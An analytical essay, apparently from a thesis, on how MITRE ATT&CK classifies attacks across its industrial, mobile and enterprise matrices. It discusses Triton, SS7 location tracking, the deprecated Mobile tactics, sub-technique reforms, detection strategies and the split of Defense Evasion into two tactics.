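Mc Cabe and Houmb summarise what researchers know about the 2017 Triton attack, which targeted safety controllers. Nobody has publicly established how the attackers first got in, but they are thought to have moved from the office network to the industrial one through a badly configured firewall. They took over a workstation that engineers used to program the controllers and waited until somebody switched a controller into the mode that accepts new programs. They then installed code that gave them lasting access to the controller and full control of its configuration.

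With this control, the attackers could have disabled the safety functions, forced the controllers into an unsafe state or shut the plant down. Mc Cabe and Houmb think they may also have been able to send commands to the ordinary PLCs. However, the plant shut down before anyone saw a complete attack. Srinivasan and Karimi call the shutdown accidental, but Mc Cabe and Houmb find it unclear from the literature whether the malware caused it directly or the operators stopped the plant as a precaution.

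Triton is therefore a strong example of inhibition with no confirmed impairment. In the tank example, the attackers would have reached the controller for the 9 m trip, but nobody would know whether they planned to start the pump. Enterprise's tactics could describe how the Triton attackers reached the workstation, but could not properly record why they targeted a safety controller.

The device an attacker reaches isn't enough to determine the tactic, though. An attacker who only wanted to stop production could make a safety controller trip the process when nothing was wrong. Impair Process Control would describe this better than inhibition, because the attacker would be using the safeguard to disrupt the process.

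A 2014 attack on a German steel mill came closer to completing the sequence. Srinivasan and Karimi report that the attackers disabled the ability to shut down a blast furnace and that the mill suffered significant physical damage. The attack involved inhibition followed by impact, although they don't mention in their summary what disturbed the furnace.

Triton also shows an overlap between the Inhibit Response Function and Impact tactics. MITRE defines Loss of Safety, an Impact technique, as compromising the functions that keep a process safe, which is very close to inhibiting them. An analyst may therefore record the same tampering twice, as an action and as its result.

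Impair Process Control also overlaps with Impact. MITRE lists changed setpoints and false commands as methods of *Manipulation of Control*, an Impact technique, but both also count as impairment. In MITRE's example, a Polish student recorded the signals of Łódź's tram system and replayed them with a remote control, derailing four trams. The replayed signal is an *Unauthorized Message* and the movement of the track switch is *Manipulation of Control*, but they happened almost together.

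The distinction between impairment and impact is easiest to use when there is a delay between them. In the tank example, 40 minutes pass between the changed setting and the overflow, and defenders can do something different at each stage. With a tram or a circuit breaker, impairment and impact may be a second apart.

### Whether the matrix describes enough of the process

Mc Cabe and Houmb argue that the ICS matrix still concentrates on control systems and says too little about the physical processes attached to them. This could matter for the tank. Starting the pump when the tank holds 2 m of water leaves 80 minutes before an overflow, while the same command at 8.9 m leaves 11 minutes. Both commands count as an Unauthorized Message, but an attacker who chose the second moment on purpose probably understood the process much better.

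Timing matters even more in a power grid. Mc Cabe and Houmb point to the Texas blackout of 2021, when the grid's frequency, which should be 60 Hz, fell below 59.4 Hz for about four minutes. Grid operators estimated that nine minutes at that level could have blacked out the whole grid. The matrix can describe a command that disconnects a generator, but not how close the grid was to collapse when the attacker sent it.

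The study reviewed published accounts of Russian groups that had attacked industrial systems and proposed additions based on what they had done. The researchers then discussed these with the four interviewees:

| Proposed addition | What it would describe | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Societal impact | Harm to the public when an essential service fails | All four agreed |
| Cascading effect | A failure that spreads through connected systems | Three agreed, one was neutral |
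| Exploiting process control | A new tactic for attacks that exploit a process's need for stability | Three agreed, two of them strongly; one was neutral |
| State manipulation | Changing a physical state, such as pressure or the position of a breaker | One agreed, three were neutral |
| Inhibit recovery | Delaying the return to normal operation | All four agreed |

A sixth proposal, about whether techniques such as Brute Force I/O really belong to the physical domain, drew almost no opinions.

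Mc Cabe and Houmb acknowledge that four interviews are too few to show that practitioners in general want these changes. They also inferred each person's level of agreement from the conversation. The interviewees' more general complaints may be better evidence, since these came from the interviewees' own work. One called ATT&CK "too Spartan", which the researchers took to mean that it mostly covers large, advanced attacks. Another found that it still focused on "IT attacks" and had limited value for understanding threats to processes.

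One objection is that some of these additions lack evidence from real attacks. Mc Cabe and Houmb expected to find attacks made directly through the physical layer, but found none by the groups they studied. The attackers generally came in through office networks and sent commands to controllers. Mc Cabe and Houmb use the Texas blackout and the 2025 blackout in Spain to illustrate cascading failures, but neither was a cyberattack. The blackouts show that a grid can fail this way, but they aren't evidence that attackers have learned how to cause such a failure.

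The researchers suggest collecting evidence with honeypots, which are decoy systems that record what intruders do. One existing honeypot simulates a water tank. A decoy with a realistic process could show whether attackers pay attention to the physical state of that process, provided it fooled the skilled ones. In the meantime, unobserved attacks may fit better in a model such as EMB3D, a MITRE threat model for embedded devices that includes laboratory and theoretical work.

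Some of the proposed additions also duplicate entries already in the matrix. The study's main examples of state manipulation are circuit breakers that attackers opened in Ukraine. The matrix already covers the command under Unauthorized Message and the result under Manipulation of Control. Similarly, the researchers say that combining techniques from the two invented tactics could achieve what they call exploiting process control. The tank attack is such a combination, so it needs no third tactic.

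Adding physical detail would also make the matrix less general. Frequency is critical to a power grid, while the interviewees talked about drilling mud on an oil platform. If MITRE wrote techniques for each process, most users would have to ignore most of them. MITRE's separate matrix for embedded systems, the computers built into larger devices, once had individual entries for manipulating electrical signals, gas systems and fluid systems. MITRE has since merged them into one broad technique, Data Manipulation, and kept the physical details as examples. It could do much the same in the ICS matrix by recording the state of the process in the procedure examples when investigators know it.

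An entry for societal impact could be useful for risk assessment, which the interviewees use ATT&CK for as well as detection. Societal impact is a consequence and not a behaviour, so the entry wouldn't help anyone detect an attack, but the same is true of Loss of Productivity and Revenue, which the catalogue already includes. Including a utility's lost income but not the homes left without heating is odd.

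The criticism is also fair where attackers exploit a safeguard that works correctly. Mc Cabe and Houmb cite analysts who thought the malware in the 2016 attack on Ukraine's grid could have used the grid's own protective functions to cause instability, for example by isolating a substation. The Inhibit Response Function tactic covers preventing a response, but here the attacker would want to trigger one. MITRE covers part of this under Unauthorized Message, which includes triggering alarms to mislead staff or affect a process, but a reader who looked only at the tactics could easily miss it.

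Of the proposed tactics, Inhibit Recovery has the best evidence. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, attackers made it harder to restore electricity by corrupting the firmware of communication adapters, disabling backup power and wiping data. The Enterprise matrix already has a technique called Inhibit System Recovery, for deleting backups and turning off recovery services. In the ICS matrix, Data Destruction covers deleted backups but not physical destruction meant to delay repairs. Mc Cabe and Houmb give the example of Fuxnet, malware that destroyed the memory chips of thousands of sensors in Russia, so that their owners had to replace the devices.

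## Placing mobile attacks that never touch the phone

MITRE added tactics for industrial systems because attackers had goals that Enterprise did not cover. It created two tactics in the Mobile domain for a different reason, to cover attackers who never get into the phone. Their techniques ranged from jamming a phone's signal to finding its owner through the telephone network. MITRE has since deprecated both tactics and moved techniques from them to other tactics based on the attacker's goal.

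### What a malicious app has to get past

Most of the Mobile matrix covers attackers who get into the phone, usually with a malicious app. The sandbox keeps the app from reading other apps' data, so much of what it can steal depends on permissions. MITRE groups calendars, call logs, contacts, text messages and account details under one technique, Protected User Data, because an app must declare in advance that it will request access to them. iOS gives apps no standard way to read call logs or texts, so an attacker would normally have to break the phone's protections first.

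Attackers tend to respond to new restrictions with new techniques. Since Android 9, an idle app in the background can't use the camera or microphone. A malicious app can get around this restriction by showing a permanent notification, which makes Android treat it as an app in use. MITRE calls this Foreground Persistence. A more recent entry, Virtualization Solution, covers attackers who use virtualisation software to escape the Android sandbox.

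Official app stores add another obstacle, because Google and Apple check apps before publishing them. An attacker can submit a harmless app, wait until people trust it and have granted it permissions, and then add malicious code in an update. The attacker can also leave the malicious code out of the app and have the app download it after installation.

An attacker who works through the telephone network can learn roughly where a phone is without an app or a permission. The network must have this location to deliver calls, and the attacker can obtain it from there.

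### NIST's catalogue of threats

A year before MITRE released ATT&CK for Mobile, the US standards agency NIST published a draft Mobile Threat Catalogue. Franklin, Brown and colleagues (2016) write in *Assessing Threats to Mobile Devices & Infrastructure* that it mainly covers apps and other software, networks, the supply chain and the wider mobile ecosystem. Five of the paper's seven authors worked for MITRE.

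NIST's Mobile Threat Catalogue had a looser standard of evidence than ATT&CK. According to the *Mobile Threat Catalogue Overview*, NIST engineers began with a review of the security literature. They left out estimates of how likely each threat was and how much harm it would do, because they had no basis for them without assessing a particular organisation's phones. NIST also defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could cause harm, so the catalogue includes losing a phone, which can happen without an attacker.

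ATT&CK's references show that it drew on the NIST catalogue. The entry for tracking a phone through the telephone network still has the NIST identifier CEL-38 (CEL stands for cellular). In 2022, the entry for jamming cited four NIST threats involving cellular networks, local wireless networks and satellite positioning. Entries for on-device attacks, such as screen capture, also cited the catalogue.

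Some of the early evidence was of the kind NIST accepted, although a reference doesn't prove that MITRE took a technique from NIST. MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat information, has a copy of early Mobile data that includes a category called "exploit via cellular network". One entry in that category relied on researchers' demonstrations, including a 2009 attack on the iPhone through text messages. For another early technique, Manipulate Device Communication, MITRE cited a 2014 finding that 68% of the 1,000 most popular free Android apps had at least one flaw in how they encrypted their traffic. The finding didn't show that anyone was exploiting these flaws.

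Jamming was better documented, though the cases involved individuals rather than spies or organised criminals. MITRE cited press reports about a man who kept a jammer in his car to stop other drivers from making calls, a Florida teacher who blocked students' phones, and a man accused of jamming passengers' phones on the Chicago subway.

### Network Effects and Remote Service Effects

MITRE's *Network Effects* describes attackers trying to intercept or manipulate traffic to or from a device. Y-Security's *TA0038 Network Effects*, a copy of the fuller text, dates the tactic to October 2018 and specifies that its techniques need no access to the device itself. MITRE's *Remote Service Effects* covers attempts to control or monitor a phone through remote services, such as Google's or Apple's find-my-phone service or the server an employer uses to manage its staff's phones.

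Neither tactic fits well with ATT&CK's idea of a tactic as the attacker's immediate goal. Someone who abuses a telephone network wants a person's location or messages, or wants the phone to stop working. The techniques in each column instead shared the attacker's position outside the phone. Location tracking didn't fit even the short definition of Network Effects, because the attacker queries the network and leaves the phone's traffic alone.

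MITRE began moving the techniques in version 11, on 25 April 2022, when it reorganised Mobile around sub-techniques. It released the new structure as a beta and kept the version 10 matrix as the official one for the time being. MITRE's release notes list changes to techniques but not to tactics, and the pages for the two tactics carry a deprecation warning without a date or a reason. MITRE most likely deprecated the tactics because the reorganisation left too few techniques under them. Once it had classed a network attack as a form of an existing technique, it could list the attack under that technique's tactics.

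These are some of the results:

| Attack | Old tactic | Current technique | Current tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking a phone through the telephone network | Network Effects | Location Tracking: Impersonate SS7 Nodes | Collection, Discovery |
| Tampering with a phone's traffic | Network Effects | Adversary-in-the-Middle | Collection |
| Jamming a phone's signal | Network Effects | Network Denial of Service | Impact |
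| Moving a victim's number to another SIM card | Network Effects | SIM Card Swap | Initial Access |
| Tracking a phone through a cloud account or management server | Remote Service Effects | Location Tracking: Remote Device Management Services | Collection, Discovery |

Some attacks lost their separate entries. For example, attackers could use remote services to read a phone's cloud backup, but MITRE's later list has no technique specifically for this.

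### Finding a phone through SS7

Telephone companies use Signalling System No. 7 (SS7) to set up calls, deliver texts and serve each other's customers abroad. SS7 lacks authentication, so a network may answer a request without verifying who sent it.

MITRE's *Location Tracking* (2022) describes how an attacker can use the telephone network to find somebody. The attacker starts with the victim's phone number, poses as part of the network and asks other parts of it for information about the subscriber. The answers eventually reveal the area the phone is in or the nearest cell tower. MITRE lists the platforms as Android and iOS, but the operating system doesn't matter because the attacker queries the network, not the phone.

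There is good evidence that these attacks happen. AdaptiveMobile (2019), a mobile security company, listed location tracking among the most common attacks on signalling networks. Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, began investigating coordinated location tracking in late 2024, after unusual events appeared in the logs of firewalls that filter signalling traffic. Its report on the investigation, *Bad Connection* (2026), also cites earlier studies of how government security agencies tracked targets roaming abroad.

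ATT&CK contains much less of this evidence. In version 20, MITRE gives one procedure example for the technique, a surveillance product called Circles, and records only that Circles "can track the location of mobile devices". The entry describes a capability without identifying who used it or against whom. Because the Mobile domain has only three campaigns, readers are unlikely to find that information elsewhere in the matrix.

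Network Effects listed the technique as Exploit SS7 to Track Device Location. Glexia's copy of the old entry shows that MITRE revoked it in favour of Impersonate SS7 Nodes, a sub-technique of Location Tracking. ATT&CK marks an entry as revoked when another entry replaces it, and as deprecated when it has no replacement.

Location Tracking now brings together three quite different ways of finding a phone:

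| | Malicious app | Remote management service | SS7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | An app on the phone that can read its location | Access to the victim's cloud account or the employer's server | The phone number and a way to send signalling messages |
| What the owner might notice | An unfamiliar app or a request for permission | An unexpected sign-in to the account | Nothing on the phone |
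| Who can best prevent it | The owner or employer | Whoever controls the account or server | Telephone companies |

The old matrix listed the three methods in three different places. Having them in one entry is convenient for someone whose main worry is being found. A journalist who refuses every app access to location data can now learn from that entry that the other two methods still expose them.

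However, MITRE did not adapt its definitions to the new arrangement. It describes Location Tracking as the work of malicious or exploited apps "on the compromised device", but neither of the technique's sub-techniques requires a compromised phone. Discovery has a similar problem, because the definition reproduced by the US cybersecurity agency CISA describes attackers who have gained access to a new system and are working out what they control, whereas someone who tracks a phone through SS7 controls nothing on it.

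### Detection advice for the wrong defender

The only mitigation that MITRE lists for SS7 tracking is Interconnection Filtering, in which a telephone company checks where requests come from before answering them. An employer can't do this for its staff, but it could ask a telephone company whether the company does.

The detection advice also used to be aimed at telephone companies. Y-Security's *DET0662 Detection of Impersonate SS7 Nodes*, a copy from October 2025, suggests that carriers may be able to detect or block the attacks with firewalls and similar equipment. The May 2026 revision of MITRE's *Detection of Impersonate SS7 Nodes* (2025) was more specific. It advised defenders to look in signalling logs for unusual requests about a subscriber, such as those from unexpected network nodes.

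Version 20 replaced this with advice that makes little sense for SS7. MITRE now recommends combining records from managed phones with data from the employer's virtual private network and web gateway, which record the phone's internet connections. An SS7 request travels between telephone companies, so an employer could collect all this data and find no trace of the request.

The cause seems to be MITRE's rewrite of Mobile detection in version 20, which took account of how little Android and iOS let security tools see. The change was sensible for most of the matrix, since it spares defenders who are dealing with a malicious app from looking for data they can't get. But the phone's limits don't matter for SS7 tracking, because the evidence was never on the phone. MITRE uses almost the same wording for *Adversary-in-the-Middle* (2022), which suggests that it applied a template to the whole domain.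 If the network attacks had still been in their own column, someone might have noticed that the template didn't suit them.

Instead of ATT&CK, telephone companies can use MITRE's FiGHT, which covers 5G, or MoTIF, a framework from their trade association, the GSMA. CIRCL, a Luxembourg computer security centre, has published a copy of MoTIF. One technique in it covers attackers who send signalling messages to check whether a mobile network's equipment leaks information about itself or the network. MoTIF also lists the corresponding ATT&CK and FiGHT techniques where they exist. This helps network operators, but does little for a phone user who looks up SS7 tracking in ATT&CK and finds advice about web gateways.

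### Grouping attacks by goal or by position

Grouping by goal works well when the same defence stops an attack from several positions. Adversary-in-the-Middle is a fairly good example. An attacker can intercept traffic with a malicious app on the phone or with a rogue base station, which is a fake cell tower that the phone connects to. If the victim's apps encrypt their traffic properly, both methods may yield nothing useful. The other mitigation MITRE lists is a recent operating system, which makes it harder for an app to redirect traffic through a virtual private network but doesn't protect against a fake tower.

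Grouping the three methods of location tracking helps a reader understand the risk, but each method needs separate advice on prevention and detection. Refusing an app permission to read the phone's location doesn't affect an SS7 request, and filtering signalling messages doesn't stop an app.

Classifying a method under a single goal can also leave out its other uses. AdaptiveMobile's list of signalling attacks includes location tracking, intercepting or redirecting calls, fraud and denial of service. Posing as part of the network could presumably help with several of these, but Impersonate SS7 Nodes is a sub-technique of Location Tracking, so it covers only tracking. Its name also ties it to an ageing protocol. In 2019, AdaptiveMobile warned that attacks were spreading to Diameter, which 4G networks use for signalling.

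SIM Card Swap is an awkward fit for the general tactics. A criminal gets the victim's number transferred to a SIM card in the criminal's own phone, and then receives the victim's calls and texts, including login codes. MITRE lists the technique under Initial Access as a way to "gain access to mobile devices", but the attacker gains access only to the phone number, and the victim's phone loses service.

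MITRE could have preserved the old distinction in the "tactic type" field, an optional label on mobile entries that shows whether the attacker has access to the device. During the 2022 reorganisation, it instead changed the label for jamming from "Without Adversary Device Access" to "Post-Adversary Device Access". The new label is wrong for the Florida teacher, who didn't need access to the students' phones. Adversary-in-the-Middle has the same label even though it includes fake cell towers, and the SS7 entry has no label. MITRE still says in its introduction to the matrix that it covers network attacks that need no device access, but readers have to go through the techniques one at a time to find them.

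On the whole, MITRE was right to remove the two columns, because they were not goals and they separated attacks that a potential victim would want to compare. But it should have kept the information about position, particularly as correcting the tactic type would be a small job. A label showing who can see the attack would be even more useful. Network Effects combined jamming, which anyone nearby may notice because their phones stop working, with SS7 tracking, which only telephone companies can see.

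### A deleted technique returns

Version 20 also restored *Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means*, which covers apps that reach a phone from outside an official store. The technique last appeared in version 11, which MITRE replaced in October 2022, so it was missing for about four years.

MITRE can't have removed *Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means* (2018) for lack of evidence. The technique has 36 procedure examples, and for 33 of them every report that MITRE cites dates from 2020 or earlier. The examples include 33 pieces of software, about a quarter of all the software in the Mobile domain. Attackers had sent links by text message, built websites that imitated the Play Store, and placed apps in unofficial stores.

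The other three examples have newer sources. One is KoSpy, spyware that attackers distributed through an unofficial store and researchers attributed to a North Korean group in 2025. Another is NGate, which spread through fake banking and lottery websites and relays a bank card's contactless signal to steal cash. This technique disappeared from the Mobile list in 2022 and came back in 2026, so counts of techniques in each version don't reflect that attackers were using it the whole time.

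While the technique was absent, MITRE could record some of these cases under Phishing, which covers malicious content that attackers send to users. But Phishing doesn't cover an app that someone finds in an unofficial store. The restored technique overlaps with Phishing because it explicitly includes links and attachments in messages, so an analyst with a report of a malicious link in a text message may reasonably use either or both.

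Five of the restored entry's examples, including Twitoor and SimBad, describe only malware that can install more apps on a phone. An attacker whose malware can do this already has access to the phone, so these are poor examples of Initial Access.

The entry also lists no mitigations, because the technique abuses features of the system and preventive controls can't easily stop it. This is too pessimistic. *Deliver Malicious App via Other Means*, an older version of MITRE's text, states that many phones accept apps only from an authorised store, which would prevent the attack. The examples support the older text. The people behind Marcher, for instance, had to tell victims how to change an Android security setting before the malicious app would install. An employer that manages its staff's phones can often lock such a setting.

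The new detection advice is better. For managed Android phones, MITRE recommends matching an app download from an unapproved source with a later installation on the same phone. The version 20 approach works here because the attack takes place on a device the employer can monitor.

The companion technique, MITRE's *Deliver Malicious App via Authorized App Store*, is still deprecated. Application Versioning covers apps that become malicious in a later update, but no entry as directly covers apps that were already malicious when the store accepted them. The catalogue is therefore clearer about apps from outside the official stores than about malicious apps that pass the stores' checks.

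This was the second such reversal in a year. Version 18 brought back Abuse Accessibility Features, which MITRE had deprecated in version 7, according to Cybersecurity Help's *MITRE releases ATT&CK V18 with major updates across enterprise, mobile, and ICS*. Android's accessibility features help people with disabilities use a phone, and malware can misuse them to steal sensitive data. Both techniques returned under their own names. The delivery technique also kept its 2018 identifier, T1476, so old reports that cite the number match a current entry again, which they would not if MITRE had written a new technique.

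### Linked messaging accounts

Version 18 also added Linked Devices, a technique that might once have belonged under Remote Service Effects. Signal and WhatsApp let people link other devices, such as a laptop, to their account to read and send messages. In this technique, the attacker gets their own device linked to the victim's account. According to MITRE, the attacker can then collect messages and contacts, send messages as the victim and keep this access over time.

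The attacker doesn't need to run code on the phone or defeat the app's encryption, because the service treats the new device as one of the victim's own. As with the stolen Drift tokens, a legitimate connection gives the attacker lasting access. The attacker wants to collect messages and keep collecting them, which fits the ordinary goals of Collection and Persistence. The old tactic fits less well because it covered controlling or monitoring a device, and here the attacker monitors an account.

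This attack doesn't have to touch the phone's software, but unlike SS7 tracking, it is visible to the victim. Both apps list linked devices, so the owner can look for one they don't recognise and remove it.

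## Choosing how finely to divide tactics and techniques

MITRE gave linked messaging accounts a separate entry, but put three very different ways of finding a phone into one technique, Location Tracking. Both decisions concern how much behaviour a single entry should cover. Defenders may not be able to tell from a broad entry which traces to look for or which defences to use. Narrow entries make the matrix longer and leave fewer reported attacks to support each one, which is a serious drawback in the ICS domain.

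### Six tests for a separate entry

When a behaviour resembles something already in the catalogue, MITRE can create a new technique, add a sub-technique or expand an existing entry. Strom and colleagues give six points of comparison to help with the choice, and discuss process injection and SQL injection as worked examples. Their notes on the two cases fit the six tests roughly as follows:

| Test | What MITRE compares | Process injection | SQL injection |
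|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the behaviour achieves | Hides code, and may gain another program's permissions | Mostly gets the attacker into a public web server |
| Actions | How the attacker performs it | Loads code into a program that is already running | Submits malformed input to a web page, usually with an automated tool |
| Use | Who uses it, and how their use differs | Many groups | Known on public servers, with few reports from inside networks |
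| Requirements | What it needs or affects | Normal functions of Windows or Linux | A flaw in a web application |
| Detection | What a defender has to monitor | Live records of how programs interact | Web and database logs and traffic at the network's edge |
| Mitigation | What would prevent it | Hard to block, because legitimate software does the same | Secure programming |

MITRE gave process injection its own entry largely because defenders have to look for it differently. Related methods put a file on the disk or change the system's configuration, then run the code as a new program. Injected code runs inside a program that is already running, and some variants never put a file on the disk. MITRE listed the technique under both Defense Evasion and Privilege Escalation, and made its variants sub-techniques.

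MITRE added SQL injection to the description of Exploit Public-Facing Application instead of making it a separate technique, because its variants call for much the same defences. Attackers could also use SQL injection to move within a network, but there were too few reports of this to justify listing it under Lateral Movement. The variants are listed in CAPEC and CWE, MITRE's catalogues of attack patterns and software weaknesses.

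The tests have no scores or weights, and Strom and colleagues also ask whether defenders would naturally group a behaviour with others, which is a matter of opinion. The SQL injection decision is debatable because, although the variants resemble each other, the database logs that reveal them would be little help in detecting the exploitation of a flaw in another kind of server, which falls under the same broad technique.

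### The reform of Enterprise

As the Enterprise matrix grew, MITRE did not keep its techniques at a consistent level of detail. Some covered a whole class of behaviour, while others described a single trick. A Tripwire article, written when the matrix had 244 techniques, called this inconsistency its most obvious structural problem.

MITRE tested a version with sub-techniques in March 2020 and made it official in July. MITRE (2020) reports that the number of techniques fell from 266 to 156, with 272 sub-techniques under them. The catalogue grew 61% overall, to 428 entries, but users had fewer techniques to read at the top level.

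MITRE turned some old techniques into sub-techniques, such as PowerShell, which became part of Command and Scripting Interpreter. It split other techniques using behaviour they already described, which gave OS Credential Dumping its eight sub-techniques, including LSASS Memory. Process Injection received 11 sub-techniques in both ways. Three, including Process Hollowing, had been separate techniques, and the other eight came from the parent's description. MITRE also removed Commonly Used Port because its description fit most of the harmless traffic on a network.

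MITRE sometimes divided a technique without new evidence. It split Account Discovery into local, domain and cloud accounts to match the divisions in Create Account. It was stricter with API Hooking, which it narrowed to credential theft because that was what the available examples showed. Matching divisions are easier to learn, but they can produce entries that nobody has yet documented in an attack.

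Each sub-technique can have only one parent. This keeps the catalogue simple to maintain, but MITRE can't place Impersonate SS7 Nodes under both Location Tracking and a technique for intercepting calls.

### Slower changes in Mobile and ICS

According to Strom and colleagues, the reform was partly meant to make it easier to add new domains that shared techniques with existing ones. MITRE launched ICS only two months before the Enterprise test version, yet ICS did not receive its first 18 sub-techniques until April 2026, six years later. Mobile received a test version in April 2022.

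The division is still very uneven. In version 20, Enterprise has 2.1 sub-techniques for every technique, Mobile 0.6 and ICS 0.3. ICS has 78 techniques and 26 sub-techniques, so at least two-thirds of its techniques have none.

Equal numbers would be a poor target because, as Strom and colleagues accept, some techniques have no natural divisions, and MITRE has little to divide in an ICS technique with two reported examples. But uneven division makes counts hard to compare, because 78 ICS techniques and 78 Mobile techniques don't represent the same amount of detail.

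### Nine industrial techniques become sub-techniques

In version 19, MITRE revoked nine ICS techniques and replaced each with a sub-technique under one of five new parents:

| New technique | Old techniques that became sub-techniques |
|---|---|
| Block Communications | Block Serial COM |
| Block Operational Technology Message | Block Command Message; Block Reporting Message |
| Insecure Credentials | Default Credentials; Hardcoded Credentials |
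| Modify Firmware | Module Firmware; System Firmware |
| Unauthorized Message | Unauthorized Command Message; Spoof Reporting Message |

The number of ICS techniques fell from 83 to 79 because nine were removed and five were added. Nine of the 18 sub-techniques did not replace a revoked entry.

False commands and false reports have different objectives but are alike on most of the other tests. According to MITRE's *Unauthorized Message* (2026), an attacker can send either with software already in the plant, with a custom tool, or by intercepting a connection and inserting messages. Defenders can counter both by making devices verify who sent a message. One parent technique with two sub-techniques therefore seems right, since it groups the defences and keeps the attacker's objectives separate.

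Command Message has enough evidence even after the division. MITRE lists eight procedure examples for it, including Maroochy, Triton and two attacks on Ukraine's power grid, and none for the parent technique itself. The Maroochy example still combines both sub-techniques, because the attacker sent false data as well as instructions.

MITRE handles mitigations less consistently. Under the 2020 rules, a parent technique should include the mitigations of its sub-techniques. The sub-technique Command Message lists Validate Program Inputs, in which a device checks a command before acting on it. Its parent, Unauthorized Message, omits this mitigation, so an engineer who reads only the parent would miss it.

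### What users have to redo

Security teams attach ATT&CK identifiers to incident reports, detection rules and tests. A team with old ICS mappings should first replace the nine revoked identifiers. For example, T1692.001 replaces T0855, the identifier for MITRE's *Unauthorized Command Message* (2020). A program can make these replacements because every revoked entry has one successor and MITRE publishes the changes in a machine-readable file. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense also publishes a comparison of individual entries before and after the update.

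Replacing the names alone is risky because ICS now has two sub-techniques called Command Message. MITRE's *Command Message*, an entry in its D3FEND catalogue of defences, describes T1691.001 as stopping a command from reaching its target and T1692.001 as sending one without permission. A spreadsheet therefore needs the full identifier, or at least the parent technique's name.

New sub-techniques without a predecessor take more work. If one divides a technique that a team has already used, an analyst has to reread the original incident report to see whether the narrower entry applies. Enterprise users had the same problem in 2020, when a program could move an old Process Hollowing example to its new place but could not determine which form of injection an analyst had meant by "Process Injection".

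Teams also need to recalculate their coverage figures. A plant that could detect false commands but not false reports used to cover one of two techniques. It now covers half of one technique, which a dashboard that counts only parent techniques may show as full coverage or none. Similarly, if Kurt and colleagues repeated their malware study and counted parent techniques, they would find Unauthorized Message in at least as many families as they originally found Unauthorized Command Message, so the count could rise even if the malware had not changed.

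### Describing devices by what they do

ICS also has asset records, which let MITRE describe different targets without writing a technique for each. MITRE defines an asset by its function, so the same record can apply in a power grid, a refinery or a water plant.

MITRE links Command Message to eight of the 18 assets, including PLCs, safety controllers and remote terminal units, which pass readings and commands between a control centre and distant equipment. The examples come from several industries. Industroyer sent commands to remote terminal units in an attack on the electricity industry, and a group called CyberAv3ngers sent them to PLCs during a 2026 campaign against water utilities. If MITRE had divided the two kinds of message by device, it might have needed up to 16 entries, most with little evidence.

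Assets also let an engineer skip techniques that don't apply to a plant's equipment. However, MITRE links assets to techniques, not to individual examples. The owner of a device can see that Command Message applies to it, but has to read the descriptions to learn whether anyone has attacked that kind of device.

Version 18 expanded the ICS assets to include firewalls, switches, and controllers for distributed control systems (networks of controllers that run a process together), according to SecurityWeek. A network switch can therefore be an asset in ICS and part of the Network Devices platform in Enterprise. MITRE now uses platforms in ICS as well. The entry for Unauthorized Command Message used to list its platforms as "None" and now lists Windows, Linux and Embedded.

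### Detection guidance

MITRE developed detection advice for the domains at different times. In April 2022, it reorganised Enterprise's advice around the data a defender would need to collect. That October, it added the first detection advice for ICS, based on ordinary computer and network logs and industrial sources such as equipment databases. MITRE noted at the time that Mobile did not yet support structured data sources.

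The detection strategies in version 18 brought the domains closer together. Each strategy contains one or more analytics, which describe what to look for in particular data. In that release, MITRE had as many strategies as techniques and sub-techniques combined in every domain, so dividing a technique also meant writing more detection advice. The number of analytics has since grown quickly only in ICS:

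| | Version 18 (October 2025) | Version 19 (April 2026) | Version 20 (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 1,739 | 1,758 | 1,770 |
| Mobile | 211 | 211 | 211 |
| ICS | 82 | 96 | 302 |

Much of the ICS increase probably comes from separate advice for each platform. MITRE's *Detection of Unauthorized Command Message* (2025), which still has the technique's old name, now contains three analytics. On Windows and Linux, defenders look for commands from a program or user account that isn't part of the approved control software. At the device, they look for commands from an unapproved source that don't match any scheduled work or operator action.

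MITRE advises against raising an alert when an authorised person sent a command or when the command fully matches approved maintenance. This should prevent many false alarms, but the plant needs accurate lists of its control servers, safety-critical outputs and maintenance work. Those records would matter against CyberAv3ngers, who used the manufacturers' own programming software. That software might look normal, so defenders would have to check where the commands came from or whether any work was planned.

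The totals for Mobile are misleading. MITRE already counted 124 detection strategies for Mobile in version 18, yet described version 19 as only "the beginnings" of them. The number of strategies and analytics stayed the same between the two releases, while the number of data types they could use rose from 17 to 29. Most of the 2025 entries were probably older advice in a new format. A technique may also be hard to detect even when it has a detection strategy, as SS7 tracking is for employers.

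### Splitting Defense Evasion

MITRE also changes how finely it divides tactics. Defense Evasion had become the largest column in Enterprise, with 42 techniques in MITRE's *Enterprise Framework* (2023), compared with 31 for Discovery. The old definition in CISA's *Credential Access (TA0006)* included hiding malicious code, disabling security software, and techniques from other tactics if they helped an attacker get past defences.

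In April 2026 MITRE replaced the Defense Evasion tactic with two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment. MITRE defines Stealth as blending in or reducing visible signs while leaving defensive systems intact. It defines Defense Impairment as breaking security tools or the flow of data to them, so that defenders can't see or trust what is happening.

The division is useful because defenders have to respond differently to each kind of behavior. Against a stealthy attacker, they may already have the right data but need a better way to separate malicious activity from normal use. If the attacker has disabled a monitoring tool, defenders need to notice that its data has stopped or changed, because better analysis of that data won't help.

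The boundary between Stealth and Defense Impairment is not perfectly clear. MITRE's Stealth technique for exploiting software flaws includes suppressing logs, although MITRE defines Stealth to exclude interfering with the data that defenders collect. Suppressing logs fits Defense Impairment better.

Old mappings need care because Stealth kept Defense Evasion's identifier, TA0005, but has a narrower meaning. If an old report uses TA0005 for an attacker who disabled antivirus software, a new tool will show this as stealth. Revoked ICS identifiers, such as T0855, are less likely to be misread because they are visibly out of date.

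MITRE also merged the technique Impair Defenses (T1562) and two of its sub-techniques into Disable or Modify Tools (T1685) and gave the remaining sub-techniques new identifiers, so Elastic advises users to review every rule, exception or dashboard that refers to T1562. A few techniques moved from the old tactic to Execution, Lateral Movement or Privilege Escalation, so a program can't assign everything in the old tactic to one of the two new ones.

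### Matrices that drift apart

Neither Mobile nor ICS has followed. After the Enterprise split, MITRE still listed a single Defense Evasion tactic for Mobile, and MITRE a single Evasion tactic for ICS. In version 20, MITRE reports 12 tactics in each domain, the same number as before. The domains have adopted the main structural changes at different times:

| Change | Enterprise | Mobile | ICS |
|---|---|---|---|
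| Sub-techniques | 2020 | 2022, as a test version | April 2026 |
| Detection linked to data sources | April 2022 | After October 2022 | October 2022 |
| Detection strategies | October 2025 | October 2025, revised in 2026 | October 2025 |
| Stealth separate from Defense Impairment | April 2026 | No | No |

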